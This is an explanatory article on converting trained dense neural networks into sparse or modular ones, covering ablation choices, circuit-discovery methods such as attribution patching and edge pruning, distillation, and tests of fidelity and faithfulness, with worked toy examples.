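# Making dense neural networks sparse or modular after training

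## What is converted, and what counts as success

An ordinarily trained neural network is dense, meaning that almost all of its weights are nonzero, and it has no visible parts beyond its layers. Researchers have developed procedures that convert such a network, the original model, into a sparser or more modular one. Some switch off connections and leave the rest unchanged. Others retrain the network to use fewer connections, train a sparse second network to imitate it, rewrite its weights as a sum of simpler pieces, sort its neurons into groups, or split a classifier into modules that each recognise a single class. People do this to understand a model, to run it with less compute, or to reuse part of it elsewhere. The result has structure that was not visible in the original, and it is hard to tell whether the original already computed in that structured way or the conversion introduced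 the structure.

### The parts of a network

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most common one in textbooks is ReLU, which returns the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. The neuron's output on a given input is called its activation. A layer is a set of neurons that take the same inputs, so its weights form a matrix. A short stack of layers is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP.

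Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, work on a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector of numbers for each, called the residual stream. An attention head moves information between tokens. For each position, it computes how much weight to give the other positions, then combines information from them according to those weights. MLPs work on one token at a time. Heads and MLPs both read from the residual stream and add their outputs back into it, so the stream at any layer equals the embedding of the input plus everything earlier components have added (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). LayerNorm rescales a vector to a standard mean and spread. Because the rescaling depends on the whole vector, removing one component's contribution also slightly changes the scale of all the others.

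People often compare models using two measures, cross-entropy and KL divergence. Cross-entropy measures how well predictions match the truth. For a language model, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a probability of 0.5 gives a cross-entropy of 0.69. KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions, p and q, differ. It is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all possible answers, and it is zero only when the distributions are identical. If the original model gives two answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the converted model gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the most likely answer is the same, but the KL divergence is 0.23.

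### Why dense networks are hard to read

A dense layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand neurons has a million connections, and few of them mean much alone. Individual neurons are not much easier to interpret. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

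The leading explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each neuron has to help represent several. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this in a small network trained to store five features of its input in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Storing extra features causes interference, because one active feature looks like a faint version of its neighbours, but features that are rarely present are seldom active at the same time.

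Elhage and colleagues also suggested that real networks noisily simulate much larger, highly sparse ones. If that is right, a conversion could in principle recover a sparse network that the dense one already simulates. But this is still a hypothesis for large language models. Barez and colleagues point to work showing that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so a polysemantic neuron does not prove that the network is simulating a larger sparse one.

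### Four things called sparse

The word "sparse" covers at least four different properties, and a toy network with three layers is enough to separate them. Its input is three tokens, each a pair of numbers. The first layer is an attention head that averages the three pairs into one pair, (x, y). The second has three neurons:

- s = ReLU(x + y)
- d = ReLU(x − y)
- e = ReLU(y − x)

The third layer computes the output, s + 2d − e. Input A has tokens (6, 0), (0, 3) and (0, 0). Their average is (2, 1), so the neurons s, d and e take the values 3, 1 and 0, and the output is 5. Input B has tokens (3, 0), (0, 6) and (0, 0). Their average is (1, 2), so the neurons take the values 3, 0 and 1, and the output is 2.

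Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero. The second and third layers have nine weights in total, all nonzero, so their weight sparsity is 0%. Setting the weight on y to zero in each of the three neurons would raise it to 33% for every input.

Activation sparsity depends on the input. Neuron e is zero on input A and neuron d is zero on input B, so a third of the activations are zero each time, although none of the weights are zero.

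Attention sparsity concerns the links between tokens. The toy head gives each token a weight of one third, while a sparse head might put all its weight on the first token. The matrices inside the sparse head could still be fully dense. Barez and colleagues describe a method that fine-tunes a trained language model until each head attends only to specific tokens, while keeping performance close to the original's.

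Edge sparsity counts connections between nodes, the units of the computation. The edge from the toy head to a neuron carries both x and y, so it involves two weights. Deleting the weight on y in every neuron leaves all three of those edges in place, whereas cutting the edge to e removes two weights. In a transformer, weight sparsity and edge sparsity are even less closely linked. A later head applies one set of weights to the sum of everything in the residual stream, so a researcher can cut the edge from an earlier head by subtracting that head's contribution from the later head's input. Every weight in both heads stays nonzero.

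A claim that a model is "95% sparse" means little unless we know which unit was counted. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) analysed the same language models using two definitions of a node. The models had between 234 and 1,188 nodes when each attention head and each whole MLP counted as one, and between 229,376 and 350,208 when each MLP neuron did. In the transformers that Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained for *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, every nonzero weight is an edge, so the number of nonzero weights equals the number of edges.

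### Switching a part off

Ablation means replacing a part's activation with something uninformative and watching what happens to the output. The replacement can be zero, the part's mean activation over some set of inputs, or its value on another input (resample ablation, also known as activation patching). The choice matters a great deal. Here is the toy network's output on input A, normally 5, with one neuron ablated at a time:

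| Neuron ablated | Zero | Mean over A and B | Value on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| d | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| e | 5 | 4.5 | 4 |

In the zero column, s matters most and e doesn't matter at all. The other two columns show the reverse, because s equals 3 on both inputs. Zero ablation deletes that constant, while mean and resample ablation delete only what varies between inputs. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains this distinction. Researchers often want to delete only what varies, since that separates one narrow skill from the generic grammar processing that every sentence needs.

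The choice of ablation method also decides what counts as a circuit, meaning a subset of nodes and edges that still produces a given behaviour when everything else is ablated. In the toy task, d and e form a perfect circuit under mean ablation, because the outputs stay at 5 and 2, but not under zero ablation, which changes the outputs to 2 and −1.

Each replacement has a drawback. Zero is arbitrary and may push later components outside the range they were trained on. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that with zero ablation a reduced model needed more components to keep performing well. A mean can also be a value the network never produces. Resampling misses whatever the two inputs have in common. In an example from Gao and colleagues, the model must recall whether a Python variable is a set or a string. Their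 paired prompts shared the variable's name, so resampling within a pair would miss the whole mechanism that copies the name forward.

Researchers also choose whether to ablate nodes or edges. Ablating a node changes the input to everything downstream, while ablating an edge changes the input to one later component. Miller and colleagues tabulated seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure.

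### What a conversion can yield

The simplest product is a subset of the original network. A mask, a set of on/off switches on weights, nodes or edges, selects the parts to keep and leaves their weights unchanged. If the subset reproduces a behaviour, this shows that the original contains parts that can produce it, but not that the full model relies on them. The pair d and e reproduces the toy outputs only because mean ablation supplies the constant from s, and a search through millions of possible masks may find one that works only while everything around the selected parts is frozen.

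Retraining starts from the original model's weights and changes them. It can itself drive connections towards zero, or it can follow pruning to recover lost accuracy. Low-rank adapters (LoRA) reduce the resources this training needs. They keep the original matrix W frozen and train only two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and an inner width of 8, that means training 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. But BA generally has no zeros, so merging it into a pruned matrix makes the removed weights nonzero again unless the pruning mask is reapplied. If retraining succeeds, we know that it can reach a sparse solution from the original weights. We can't conclude from that alone that the original model was using that solution, because training could have built a new one.

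A student is a separate network trained to imitate the original or one of its layers. The standard method is knowledge distillation. Both networks produce a raw score z for each answer, and a softmax turns each score into a probability, exp(z/T) divided by the sum of exp(z/T) over all answers. A higher temperature T gives the less likely answers more weight. Training minimises the KL divergence from the original's softened probabilities to the student's, often alongside the cross-entropy on the true labels.

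Distillation often produces an inexact copy of the teacher. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distilled image classifiers into students of identical architecture, so a perfect copy was possible. With LeNet-5, a very small network, on handwritten digits, the student's top answer matched the teacher's on over 99% of test images, given enough examples. With the larger ResNet-56 on a harder dataset, agreement stayed far lower even with extra synthetic images, and they attributed much of the gap to the difficulty of optimisation. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found that agreement never reached 100% when a network was distilled into its own architecture.

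A student can match the original network's outputs perfectly and still compute them differently. For example, a student with two neurons that computes 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(x − y) gives exactly the toy network's output whenever x and y are not negative. But it has five nonzero weights where the original has nine, and none of its neurons computes the sum x + y. Inferring the original's structure from the student's would therefore be a mistake.

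The fourth product is an exact rewriting, in which the new parts add up to the old weights, so the outputs cannot change. The toy's second layer can split into one piece that takes x + y and feeds s, and another that takes x − y and feeds d positively and e negatively. It can also split into a piece for x and a piece for y. Both splits are exact but describe the network differently, so choosing the parts, known as parameter components, requires a further criterion such as simplicity. Many methods give up exactness to get simpler parts. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces a matrix with the product of two sparse ones that only approximates it. Sorting neurons into modules, groups that an analyst treats as single parts, is a limiting case of exact rewriting because it adds labels without changing the weights.

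### Three tests of success

The easiest test is fidelity, meaning whether the converted model gives the same outputs as the original on the kind of data used for the conversion. Common measures are the share of inputs on which the two models' top answers agree, the average KL divergence between their output distributions, and the change in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy can stay nearly the same even when individual predictions change.

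Agreement between a student and its teacher needs a baseline, because two models' accuracies alone limit how often they can agree. Stanton and colleagues imagine three independently trained models with accuracies of 55%, 75% and 95%. The first and third can agree on at most 60% of inputs, while the second and third must agree on at least 70%, even though none was distilled from another. Stanton and colleagues propose distilling a second student in the same way from an unrelated teacher, then checking whether the first student agrees with the original teacher more than the second student does. Measuring a student's performance is no substitute for measuring agreement. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between how well students performed and how closely they agreed with their teachers.

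A harder test is whether the outputs still match on unfamiliar inputs. When the input tokens average to (−1, 0), the toy network returns −1, but the two-neuron student returns 0. Testing only on non-negative numbers could not have exposed this difference. For anyone who plans to deploy the converted model, or to draw conclusions about how the original behaves in rare situations, this test matters more than slightly closer agreement on familiar data.

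The hardest criterion is faithfulness, which requires the converted model to perform the same internal computation as the original. Testing it means intervening on both models. Raising s by 1 in the toy network raises the output by 1, so a faithful conversion should have some counterpart to s that behaves the same way, but the student has none. Barez and colleagues describe a more systematic version, interchange interventions, which swap activations between inputs to check whether a part carries the quantity an explanation assigns to it.

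Papers often use the word "faithfulness" more loosely. Miller and colleagues state that they measure it through fidelity, the similarity between the ablated model's outputs and the full model's, and much of the work on circuits does the same. But models can share an ability and still differ internally. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2, which has 12 layers, with its 6-layer student DistilGPT2 on continuing a sequence of numbers. The student kept the broad ability, but it had no counterpart to an early attention head that picks out similar earlier items in GPT-2, and it relied more heavily on fewer components. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trains for internal agreement directly by adding a term that aligns the student's components with the teacher's circuits. However, *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of open models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that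 neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms guarantees that two models' outputs will be attributed to the same causes.

How much of this a conversion has to pass depends on its purpose.

| Purpose | Suitable procedures | Test that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Explain one behaviour | Learn a mask on the frozen original; train a sparse student on a narrow task | Same internal computation |
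| Inspect a whole model | Retrain it with fewer connections; train a sparse student beside it; rewrite its weights; cluster its neurons | Same internal computation, across many behaviours |
| Reuse parts | Cut a classifier into per-class modules; divide a dense layer into experts | Same outputs, including on unfamiliar inputs |

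## Pruning a frozen network down to one behaviour

The conversion that changes the model least is to freeze its weights and mask some of its connections. The mask can only select from connections the model already has, so this method is less able than retraining to introduce new structure, but the resulting circuit still needs further checks.

### From a pair of prompts to a circuit

The usual test case is indirect object identification, or IOI. Given "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", a language model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues introduced the task and found a circuit for it in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters. They used path patching, which, as the survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) explains, changes the signal along one chosen route through the model and leaves the others alone. Later researchers automated most of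 the search. The procedure now runs roughly like this:

1. Write pairs of clean and corrupted prompts, and a score that separates them. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, changed the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves Mary and John about equally likely. Their score is the logit difference, meaning the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John".
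2. Choose the units. They took attention heads and whole MLPs as nodes, which gives GPT-2 small 32,491 edges. There are so many because each head has three separate inputs (a query and a key, which decide where it looks, and a value, which decides what it copies), and each of these can read from every node in earlier layers.
3. Choose the ablation. In this case, every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the corrupted prompt.
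4. Search for the smallest set of edges that keeps the score high. Nobody can try all the subsets of 32,491 edges, so this step needs one of the shortcuts described below.
5. Measure fidelity. Hanna and colleagues use (m − b′)/(b − b′), where m is the circuit's score and b and b′ are the full model's scores on clean and corrupted prompts. If b is 3, b′ is 0 and m is 2.4, fidelity is 0.8. They aimed for at least 0.85 with 1–2% of the edges, or about 325 to 650.
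6. Test sufficiency and necessity. A high score in step 5 shows that the circuit is sufficient. To test necessity, ablate the circuit, leave everything else running, and check that the behaviour collapses.

Resampling misses whatever the two prompts share. Both IOI prompts introduce Mary and John in the same positions, so the search can only find the parts of the network that depend on John's name appearing twice. In *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead corrupted their IOI prompts by filling the same template with names from a random other example. Their search and Hanna's therefore test slightly different things, even though the task has the same name.

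Bhaskar and colleagues also point out that earlier studies tested circuits on the same prompts used to find them. Bhaskar's team kept separate test prompts, which seems like the minimum precaution for any search over thousands of switches.

Some components push the model towards the wrong answer, and leaving them out can make a circuit score better than the full model. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues select edges by the absolute size of their effect, so that the circuit can include harmful edges too. A circuit can pass the sufficiency test but fail the necessity test. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, either copy may be enough alone, and removing one will do little damage.

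### Ranking edges by estimated effect

The direct way to find important edges is to ablate them one at a time. ACDC, an automated method from 2023, does this greedily, deleting each edge whose removal changes the score by less than a threshold. It has to run the model again for every edge it tests, which takes a great deal of compute in large models.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, run the model on the clean and the corrupted prompt, then make one backward pass to get gradients. The score of an edge from node u to node v is

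(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where zᵤ and z′ᵤ are u's clean and corrupted outputs and L is the loss. This multiplies the size of the change by the slope of the loss at the clean prompt. The k edges with the largest absolute scores form the circuit.

A slope can be a poor guide to a large change. The earlier toy network shows two ways in which it fails. Its attention head outputs (2, 1) on input A and (1, 2) on input B, and these feed three neurons: s = ReLU(x + y), d = ReLU(x − y) and e = ReLU(y − x). With A as the clean input, B as the corrupted one, and the network's output s + 2d − e in place of a loss, the effects of ablating each edge are:

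| Edge from the head to | True change in output | EAP | EAP-IG, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | −2 | −4 | −2.4 |
| e | −1 | 0 | −0.8 |

Neuron e is off on input A, so its slope there is zero and edge attribution patching (EAP) misses its effect. Neuron d is on, but EAP overestimates how far its output falls, because it extends the slope past the point where ReLU stops the output at zero.

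The last column comes from EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which Hanna and colleagues introduced. It replaces the single gradient with an average over m blends of the two prompts:

(z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂L(s′ + (k/m)(s − s′))/∂(input of v), for k = 1 to m.

Here s and s′ are the token embeddings of the clean and corrupted prompts. They found m = 5 was enough in practice. The averaging also makes KL divergence usable as the loss. Plain EAP takes gradients only at the unablated model, whose divergence from itself is at its minimum of zero, so every gradient is zero.

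EAP's estimates are rough in real models. On a task about completing Python docstrings, Syed and colleagues found that EAP scores explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects and overestimated them by about a factor of two. They still concluded that EAP beat ACDC overall, because they judged each method by how well it recovered circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues argue that overlap with such circuits is no substitute for measuring fidelity. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits had essentially no fidelity until they reached 1,000 edges. EAP scored the edge from the token embeddings to the first MLP too low. Many of the heads it selected had no inputs, and at 100 and 200 edges, removing the disconnected parts left an empty circuit.

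Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) matched or beat plain edge attribution patching on all six tasks tested. On indirect object identification, however, both methods levelled off at a fidelity of about 0.6, while a circuit built from true ablation effects quickly passed 0.8. This gap appeared only when the scores were computed from the logit difference, not from KL divergence, so it is probably worth trying both metrics when using EAP-IG on a new task.

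Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinearities downstream of the ablated part, not to the part's own activation function. In their tests, correcting for the local curvature of a neuron increased the error to more than 750%. Their alternative adds the next term of the Taylor expansion, ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in activation and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the output score. Computing this term takes about three times as much compute as an ordinary backward pass. The ratio of this term to the first-order estimate can also flag unreliable estimates. If the ratio is near 1, the error may be as large as the estimate, so they suggest running a low-compute screen on every component and correcting only the flagged ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, a version that splits the change into five steps cut the error by up to 82%.

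Even with better estimates, EAP would still score each edge with every other edge intact, while the finished circuit has to work with nearly all of them ablated. If two edges can replace each other, both may look unimportant and be dropped. Syed and colleagues got better results on the docstring task by running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges.

### Learning the mask by gradient descent

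The other family of methods freezes the model's weights, gives every part of the model a switch, and trains the switches together. A switch that is either 0 or 1 has no useful gradient, so each method needs a workaround.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, used random switches that are partly continuous. For weight or neuron i, with a learned parameter θᵢ, they draw a random number U between 0 and 1 and compute

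S = sigmoid((log(U/(1 − U)) + θᵢ)/β), then Z = min(1, max(0, 1.2·S − 0.1)).

The stretching and clipping in the second formula often make Z exactly 0 or 1. With β = 2/3 and θᵢ = 0, about 17% of draws are 0, about 17% are 1, and the rest fall in between. Gradients pass through the in-between values. Training minimises the task loss plus λ times the average probability that a switch is not zero. λ stays at zero for the first quarter of training and then rises gradually.

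They applied this to BERT, a language model for analysing text, and trained a small classifier on top of it. They also ran the same search on a BERT whose main layers they had reset to random weights, which helps show whether the structure was already there. For dependency parsing (working out the grammatical links between words), the masked network scored 86.9 with trained weights and 54.3 with random ones. For tagging parts of speech, the scores were 93.4 and 87.5. Parsing therefore depended heavily on what the layers had learned, but the word embeddings, the new classifier and the freedom to choose a mask were enough for most of the tagging performance.

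Edge Pruning, the method of Bhaskar and colleagues, moves these switches from weights to edges. The input to node i becomes

Σⱼ [zⱼᵢ·yⱼ + (1 − zⱼᵢ)·ỹⱼ],

where yⱼ is the current output of an earlier node and ỹⱼ is its output on the corrupted prompt. Halfway through training a switch might be at 0.7, passing a blend of the two. Since each node now receives its own mixture, the model can no longer keep one running total in the residual stream. It has to store every earlier output separately, which uses a lot of memory.

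The training loss is the KL divergence between the circuit and the full model, plus a penalty λ₁(t − s) + λ₂(t − s)², where s is the current sparsity and t is a target that rises during training. The method adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ during training to keep pushing s towards t. With edge switches alone, the search stalled at low sparsity, so Bhaskar and colleagues added a switch for each node that can remove all the edges leaving it. At the end, they round every switch to 0 or 1.

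On IOI with 30 sentence templates, they compared three methods at 96.6% edge sparsity on one H100 GPU:

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | too slow to run | – |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

Choosing between the two names at random would give a KL divergence of 0.69, so the ACDC and EAP circuits did worse than chance at this size. Edge Pruning's circuit at 98.8% sparsity did as well as ACDC's at 96.8%, which in GPT-2 small means roughly 400 edges instead of 1,000. The methods performed much more similarly on simpler tasks. Edge Pruning also recovered the exact circuit in two small transformers that a compiler had built from known programs, one of the few settings where the correct circuit is known.

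Bhaskar and colleagues then applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, which has 3.87 million edges, on the task of evaluating Boolean expressions such as "(not False) and True". With instructions in the prompt, a circuit of 1,041 edges scored 79.3%, compared with 82.0% for the full model. With worked examples in the prompt, a circuit of 1,464 edges scored 87.3%, compared with 89.3%. The two circuits shared 653 edges. Each gave the same answer as the full model only about 90% of the time, so the number of changed answers is larger than the small drop in accuracy. The run used 32 H100 GPUs. A circuit with a thousand edges is also still hard to read.

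### A hard switch for every node

Gao and colleagues mask nodes instead of edges, but much smaller ones: single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from and writes to the residual stream. Their switches are never partly open. Each node's activation xᵢ becomes

H(τᵢ)·xᵢ + (1 − H(τᵢ))·x̄ᵢ,

where H is a step function, equal to 1 if the learned parameter τᵢ is positive and 0 otherwise, and x̄ᵢ is the node's mean activation over the pretraining data. The step function is flat everywhere except at zero, so its true gradient would never move τᵢ. On the backward pass they substitute the slope of a sigmoid with temperature T:

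dH/dτ ≈ (1/T)·sigmoid(τ/T)·(1 − sigmoid(τ/T)).

This surrogate is wrong as a derivative, but it points in a useful direction and is nonzero on both sides of the step, so a node that has switched off can come back on. The objective is

cross-entropy on the task + c·k,

where k is the number of nodes switched on. The same surrogate slope multiplies both terms, so the direction in which τᵢ moves depends on a simple comparison. It rises if opening the switch reduces the cross-entropy at a rate greater than c, and falls otherwise. Gao and colleagues start their tuning from c = 0.0001.

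That rate is (xᵢ − x̄ᵢ) times the gradient of the loss, which is an attribution-patching score with the mean as the replacement value. The two families of methods therefore use much the same estimate, but mask learning recomputes it at every training step, with the other rejected parts already ablated. This can reveal parts that matter only in combination. In Gao and colleagues' tests, learned masks gave far smaller circuits than ranking nodes by attribution did, at every target loss.

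The researchers start all the τᵢ near 0.1, so that almost every node is on, and keep the τᵢ between −1 and 1. After training, they search for the value of k that just reaches a cross-entropy of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%. They then fit a scale and a shift to the circuit's output scores because the pruned models are badly calibrated, though they are unsure whether this is principled. Untuned settings give poor results, so they use 256 pruning runs for each combination of model and task. Some useless nodes still survive, and the researchers remove them by hand.

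The circuits passed the necessity test, since ablating only their nodes severely damaged performance. But the readable circuits came from models trained to be sparse from the start. Pruning ordinary dense models with a similar pretraining loss produced circuits about 16 times larger.

### The choice of units changes the answer

One of the main reasons to convert a dense model into a sparser one before studying it is that circuits in dense models are large. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that some of this apparent density came from where the circuits were measured. Earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations of the neurons inside the MLP, before a dense matrix mixes them into that output. This made the circuits for subject–verb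 agreement in Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. A likely reason is that the nonlinear function acts separately on each neuron but not on each coordinate of the output, so training favours computation that lines up with individual neurons.

RelP is an alternative to integrated gradients that treats attention patterns, normalisation factors and similar nonlinear terms as constants while computing gradients. It needs one backward pass, while the version of integrated gradients tested needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity. This matched circuits built from sparse autoencoders, which are separately trained networks that re-express activations as a few active features from a much larger set.

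If 200 of the original neurons are enough, locating a narrow behaviour may not require a conversion at all. But the connections between neurons were much less sparse than the neurons themselves. Starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to get above 80% fidelity. The neuron circuits also leave attention running normally, because only MLP neurons count as nodes. On a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the team found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. They say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

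Using coarser units can make a circuit look tiny. Cao and colleagues also tried giving each of BERT's 72 main weight matrices a single on-off switch, and still got high accuracy on tagging and parsing. The list of 72 settings is short, but each matrix left on contains 589,824 weights (768 × 768), and the mask doesn't show what those weights do.

### Pruning separately for every input

*SPADE* (Moakhar, Iofinova and colleagues, 2023) prunes an image classifier separately for each image that someone wants to explain, whereas a circuit for IOI has to work across many sentences. It makes altered copies of the image by cropping it, changing its colours and hiding random sections, then runs them all through the network and records every layer's inputs X and outputs Y. For each layer, it looks for a sparse weight matrix W that minimises ‖WX − Y‖², and replaces the original weights with W in a copy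 of the network. A standard explanation method then runs on this pruned copy. This goes beyond masking because the surviving weights can change too, but the copy is used only for the explanation and the original model stays unchanged.

To test SPADE, Moakhar and colleagues trained a ResNet50 classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever an image contained a certain emoji. A good saliency map, which marks the pixels that mattered to the decision, should then highlight the emoji. They scored the maps by AUC, the chance that a map ranks a random emoji pixel above a random pixel from elsewhere. SPADE raised the average AUC across ten saliency methods from 91.0% to 96.6%. The full version takes about 16 minutes per image. A faster version reached 94.3% and takes about 3 seconds per image when run in batches.

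Results on ordinary images were more mixed. One test reveals pixels in order of supposed importance and tracks how quickly the original model becomes confident. SPADE's fast version raised the average score from 44.2% to 47.2%, but LIME's score, the highest without pruning, fell from 73.2% to 65.4%. SPADE also needs a sparsity level for each layer, which Moakhar and colleagues tuned separately for each saliency method.

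In another SPADE experiment, 24 volunteers looked at a synthetic image that strongly activates one of a classifier's output neurons, then chose which of two regions in a real photograph would activate the same neuron. They chose correctly 56.7% of the time with images made from the original network and 69.8% with images made after SPADE, and they gave up less often with the SPADE images. The correct answers came from another saliency method, Score-CAM, applied to the unpruned network. The study is therefore a fair test of whether people can learn about the original model from SPADE's images, but only as far as Score-CAM is right about which regions matter.

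## Checking that a pruned circuit is what the model used

Searching for a mask is a form of training, because it adjusts thousands or millions of switches until the output is right. With that many switches, the search can produce a behaviour that the full model doesn't have.

### Masks that work on untrained networks

The effect is easiest to see in untrained networks. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze small image classifiers at their random starting weights and trained only a mask, learning a probability of keeping each weight. The best masks got 97.8% of handwritten digits right, compared with 97.7% for the same network with trained weights. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best figures were 76.3% with masks and 78.3% with trained weights. An untrained network without a mask would get about 10% on either dataset.

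Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, moved to ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes. They gave every weight a score and let each layer use only its top 30%. For a weight w from neuron u to neuron v, the score s changes at each step by

s ← s − α · w·zᵤ · ∂L/∂(input of v),

where zᵤ is u's output, L is the loss and α is the step size. Apart from its sign, the product after α is an attribution-patching score with zero as the replacement value. In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights, the search found a mask that kept 20.6 million of them and classified 73.3% of images correctly. An ordinary trained ResNet-34, with 21.8 million weights, has the same accuracy. Training all the weights of the Wide ResNet-50 gives 78.1%.

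Ramanujan and colleagues explain this by the number of possible masks. If a random subnetwork has a tiny probability q of being good enough, the chance that all S subnetworks fail is roughly (1 − q)^S, which approaches zero as S grows. This fits their findings that widening the network improved accuracy even when the number of kept weights stayed the same, and that the best masks kept 30% to 70% of the weights, near where the number of possible masks peaks.

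A circuit for one language task keeps perhaps a few dozen nodes, not 20 million weights, so the search has much less room to build a computation the model didn't use. But a trained model already has parts that respond to names, genders and verbs, and combining a few of them may be enough to create a new computation.

### How ablation can create a behaviour

A sum of three components is enough to show the mechanism. Each adds to a score that should be positive on prompt A and negative on prompt B:

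| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| c1 | +2 | −2 |
| c2 | −2 | +2 |
| c3 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Full model | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| c1 kept, others at zero | +2 | −2 |
| c1 kept, others at their mean | +2.5 | −1.5 |
| c1 kept, others at their value on the other prompt | +4.5 | −3.5 |

The full model gives the same score on both prompts, while c1 alone separates them perfectly. The model does contain c1, but the circuit omits c2, which normally cancels it. Changing the type of ablation doesn't help. The mean of c2 is zero, so mean ablation also removes the cancellation, and swapping in values from the other prompt makes c2 push in the same direction as c1.

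### Drori's tests on language models

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, February 2026) reported similar failures in small language models. Drori trained two-layer transformers on simple stories with most of their weights held at zero, as Gao and colleagues had done with Python code, and pruned them with the same kind of learned node mask. Gao and colleagues' main result mostly held up. The sparse models usually had smaller circuits than a dense one, and the circuits looked readable. Drori then ran four checks on whether the models worked the way the circuits suggested.

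The first used a nonsense task. In the real version, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he", or with "she" if the name is female. In the nonsense version, the right answer was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A circuit of about 30 nodes brought the cross-entropy below 0.05, or a probability of about 95% on the nonsense answer. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. Circuit size is therefore some evidence of whether the model used the circuit, but someone pruning for a new behaviour can't know in advance whether 30 nodes is suspiciously many.

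A second problem was that one pronoun circuit left out the step where the model locates the name. The circuit used a single attention head, which in the original model attends strongly from the last token back to the name. Pruning removed all of the head's query and key nodes, so the head's attention was spread evenly over the prompt. The circuit still worked because the value nodes it kept respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an average over the whole prompt still carries the name's gender.

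Some nodes also changed roles after pruning. In a circuit for a simplified version of IOI, one node tracked the gender of the first name only after pruning. In a circuit that chose between a question mark and a full stop, one node separated questions from statements only in the pruned model. Labelling these two nodes by their activations in the pruned model would misdescribe what they do in the original model.

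Finally, Drori tested the circuits on unfamiliar prompts. The simplified IOI prompts looked like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", and those used for pruning always paired a male name with a female one. Two rules give the right pronoun on such prompts. The first matches the gender of the first name, and the second picks the opposite gender to the second name. They disagree when both names are male, as in "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", where the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The original model was right on 89% of mixed-gender prompts and 81% of same-gender ones, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Drori ran the pruning 100 times with different random seeds, and 77 runs reached the target cross-entropy of 0.15. Many of those 77 circuits gave the correct pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which shows that they used the second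 rule.

Drori also scored circuits by how many of the model's 20 most important nodes they contained, measuring importance by the rise in loss when a node is ablated. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes seemed only to keep activations in their usual range, so Drori doubts this score is a good test.

These results are evidence against the pruning method, but as Drori points out, they have little bearing on whether training sparse models is a good idea. Drori also chose zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits than mean ablation, and later suspected this was a mistake. Mean ablation may have been more faithful, though its circuits needed around 100 nodes just to match a pronoun to a name.

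### Rescaling by LayerNorm

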